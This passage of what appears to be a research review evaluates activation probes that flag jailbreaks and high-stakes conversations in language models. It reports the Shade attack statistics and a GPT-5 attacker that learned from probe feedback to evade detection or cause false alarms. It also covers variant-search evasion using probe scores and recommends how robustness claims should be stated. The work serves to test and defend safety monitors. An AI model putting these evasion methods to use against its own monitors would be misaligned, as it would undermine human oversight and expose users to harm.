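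The researchers tested the probe on recorded jailbreak attacks by Shade, an automated attacker built by the company Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attempts at 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and 1,282 had succeeded against Beam. When the researchers replayed the successful attacks, the probe flagged 1,171 before Beam began answering and another 24 during the answer. This left 87 unflagged successes and lowered the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%.

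These figures are per attempt, and Shade had made an average of 176 attempts at each behaviour. Before the probe was added, Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 behaviours. With the probe, 16 of the 88 still had at least one unflagged success. That count would matter more than the 0.56% to an attacker who can make that many attempts and needs only one success.

Shade adapted its attacks to Beam but got no feedback from the probe, so for the probe this was a static test, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. The probe's training data also included Gray Swan sessions, so the probe may have learned to recognise similar attacks. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions from real users but about 19% of the harmless Gray Swan sessions, although the second figure is imprecise.

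Alfano and colleagues leave several questions open, including whether the probe would work on other kinds of harm and whether a model could learn to evade it. Their paper reports no gradient attack on the probe. Anthropic similarly warned in 2025 that its own early probes needed further testing with adaptive attacks.

### A probe attacked without gradients

Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, gave the attacker feedback from the probe. Their probe reads the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to detect high-stakes conversations, which could lead to serious harm or large benefits. It doesn't detect jailbreaks. In ordinary tests on new datasets, it had an average AUROC of 0.91.

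The attacker was a language model with no access to gradients or weights. In each of 20 rounds, it wrote five conversations, then learned which had fooled the probe and received brief reasons from a judge. When GPT-5 tried to write high-stakes conversations that the probe would miss, it succeeded 8.0% of the time in the first round and 63.6% in the second half of the rounds. When it tried to cause false alarms, its success rate rose from 20% to 88%. Three smaller models improved much less or not at all. Each first-round figure probably comes from only about 25 conversations, but chance can't explain increases this large.

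The 63.6% figure is probably too high. GPT-5 wrote the conversations and a version of GPT-5 judged them, so the search could exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the probe's. In one run, GPT-5's summary listed university paperwork and payroll updates among its successes, and medical emergencies and evictions among its failures. Many people wouldn't call a delayed university form high-stakes, so the probe may have been right to let some of these conversations through.

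The result seems to conflict with the Gemini experiment, in which feedback didn't help, but the tasks were quite different. GPT-5 could write about anything and reuse a pattern once it had found one, while the attacker in the Gemini experiment had to get a harmful answer to a fixed request. Feedback may be most useful to attackers who are free to choose their subject.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a smaller search against a probe that reads a Llama model's activations at the start of its reply. The probe caught every attack that used either of two fixed evasion strategies. When the attacker generated 21 variants and kept the one with the lowest probe score, the probe caught only 65% of the attacks, and 30% succeeded. This search used no gradients either, but it needed the probe's score, which a deployed service would normally hide. A provider can also hide the verdict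 by flagging messages silently, but blocking a reply reveals it.

### What a claim about robustness should state

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), which concerns classifiers in general, gives a good example of an access statement. Its attacker knows the classifier's architecture, weights, defence, loss function and gradients, and may change the input by a limited amount, but can't change the training data or the weights. For a language model, the statement should also cover the system prompt, the conversation history and the opening of the reply. Boreiko and colleagues, for instance, give the attacker the weights but don't allow changes to the system prompt or the opening of the reply.

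The budget should include failed searches and restarts, since a real attacker pays for those too. Queries need a separate count for the target model and the detector, along with what the attacker learned from each query and how many flags would have led to a suspension. The claim should also name every family of attack that the tester tried, including any that failed. The three main probe evaluations differ on most of these points:

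| | Feedback from the detector | Tries | Attacks | Gradient attack on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Pass or fail while developing the attack, none in the final test | One story per request in the final test | Published jailbreaks, rewriting by a language model | None reported |
| Alfano and colleagues | None | 15,507 attempts at 88 behaviours | Recorded attacks by one automated agent | None reported |
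| Blandfort and Graham | Results and reasons after each round | 20 rounds of five conversations | Conversations written by a language model | None |

A claim for the Iris Cyber Probe could then read: "One automated attacker, which had no feedback from the probe, made 15,507 attempts to misuse Beam. With the probe set to flag about 5% of harmless test sessions, 0.56% of the attempts would have succeeded without being flagged. These successes would have covered 16 of 88 behaviours. We did not test gradient attacks or attackers who can see the probe's verdicts."
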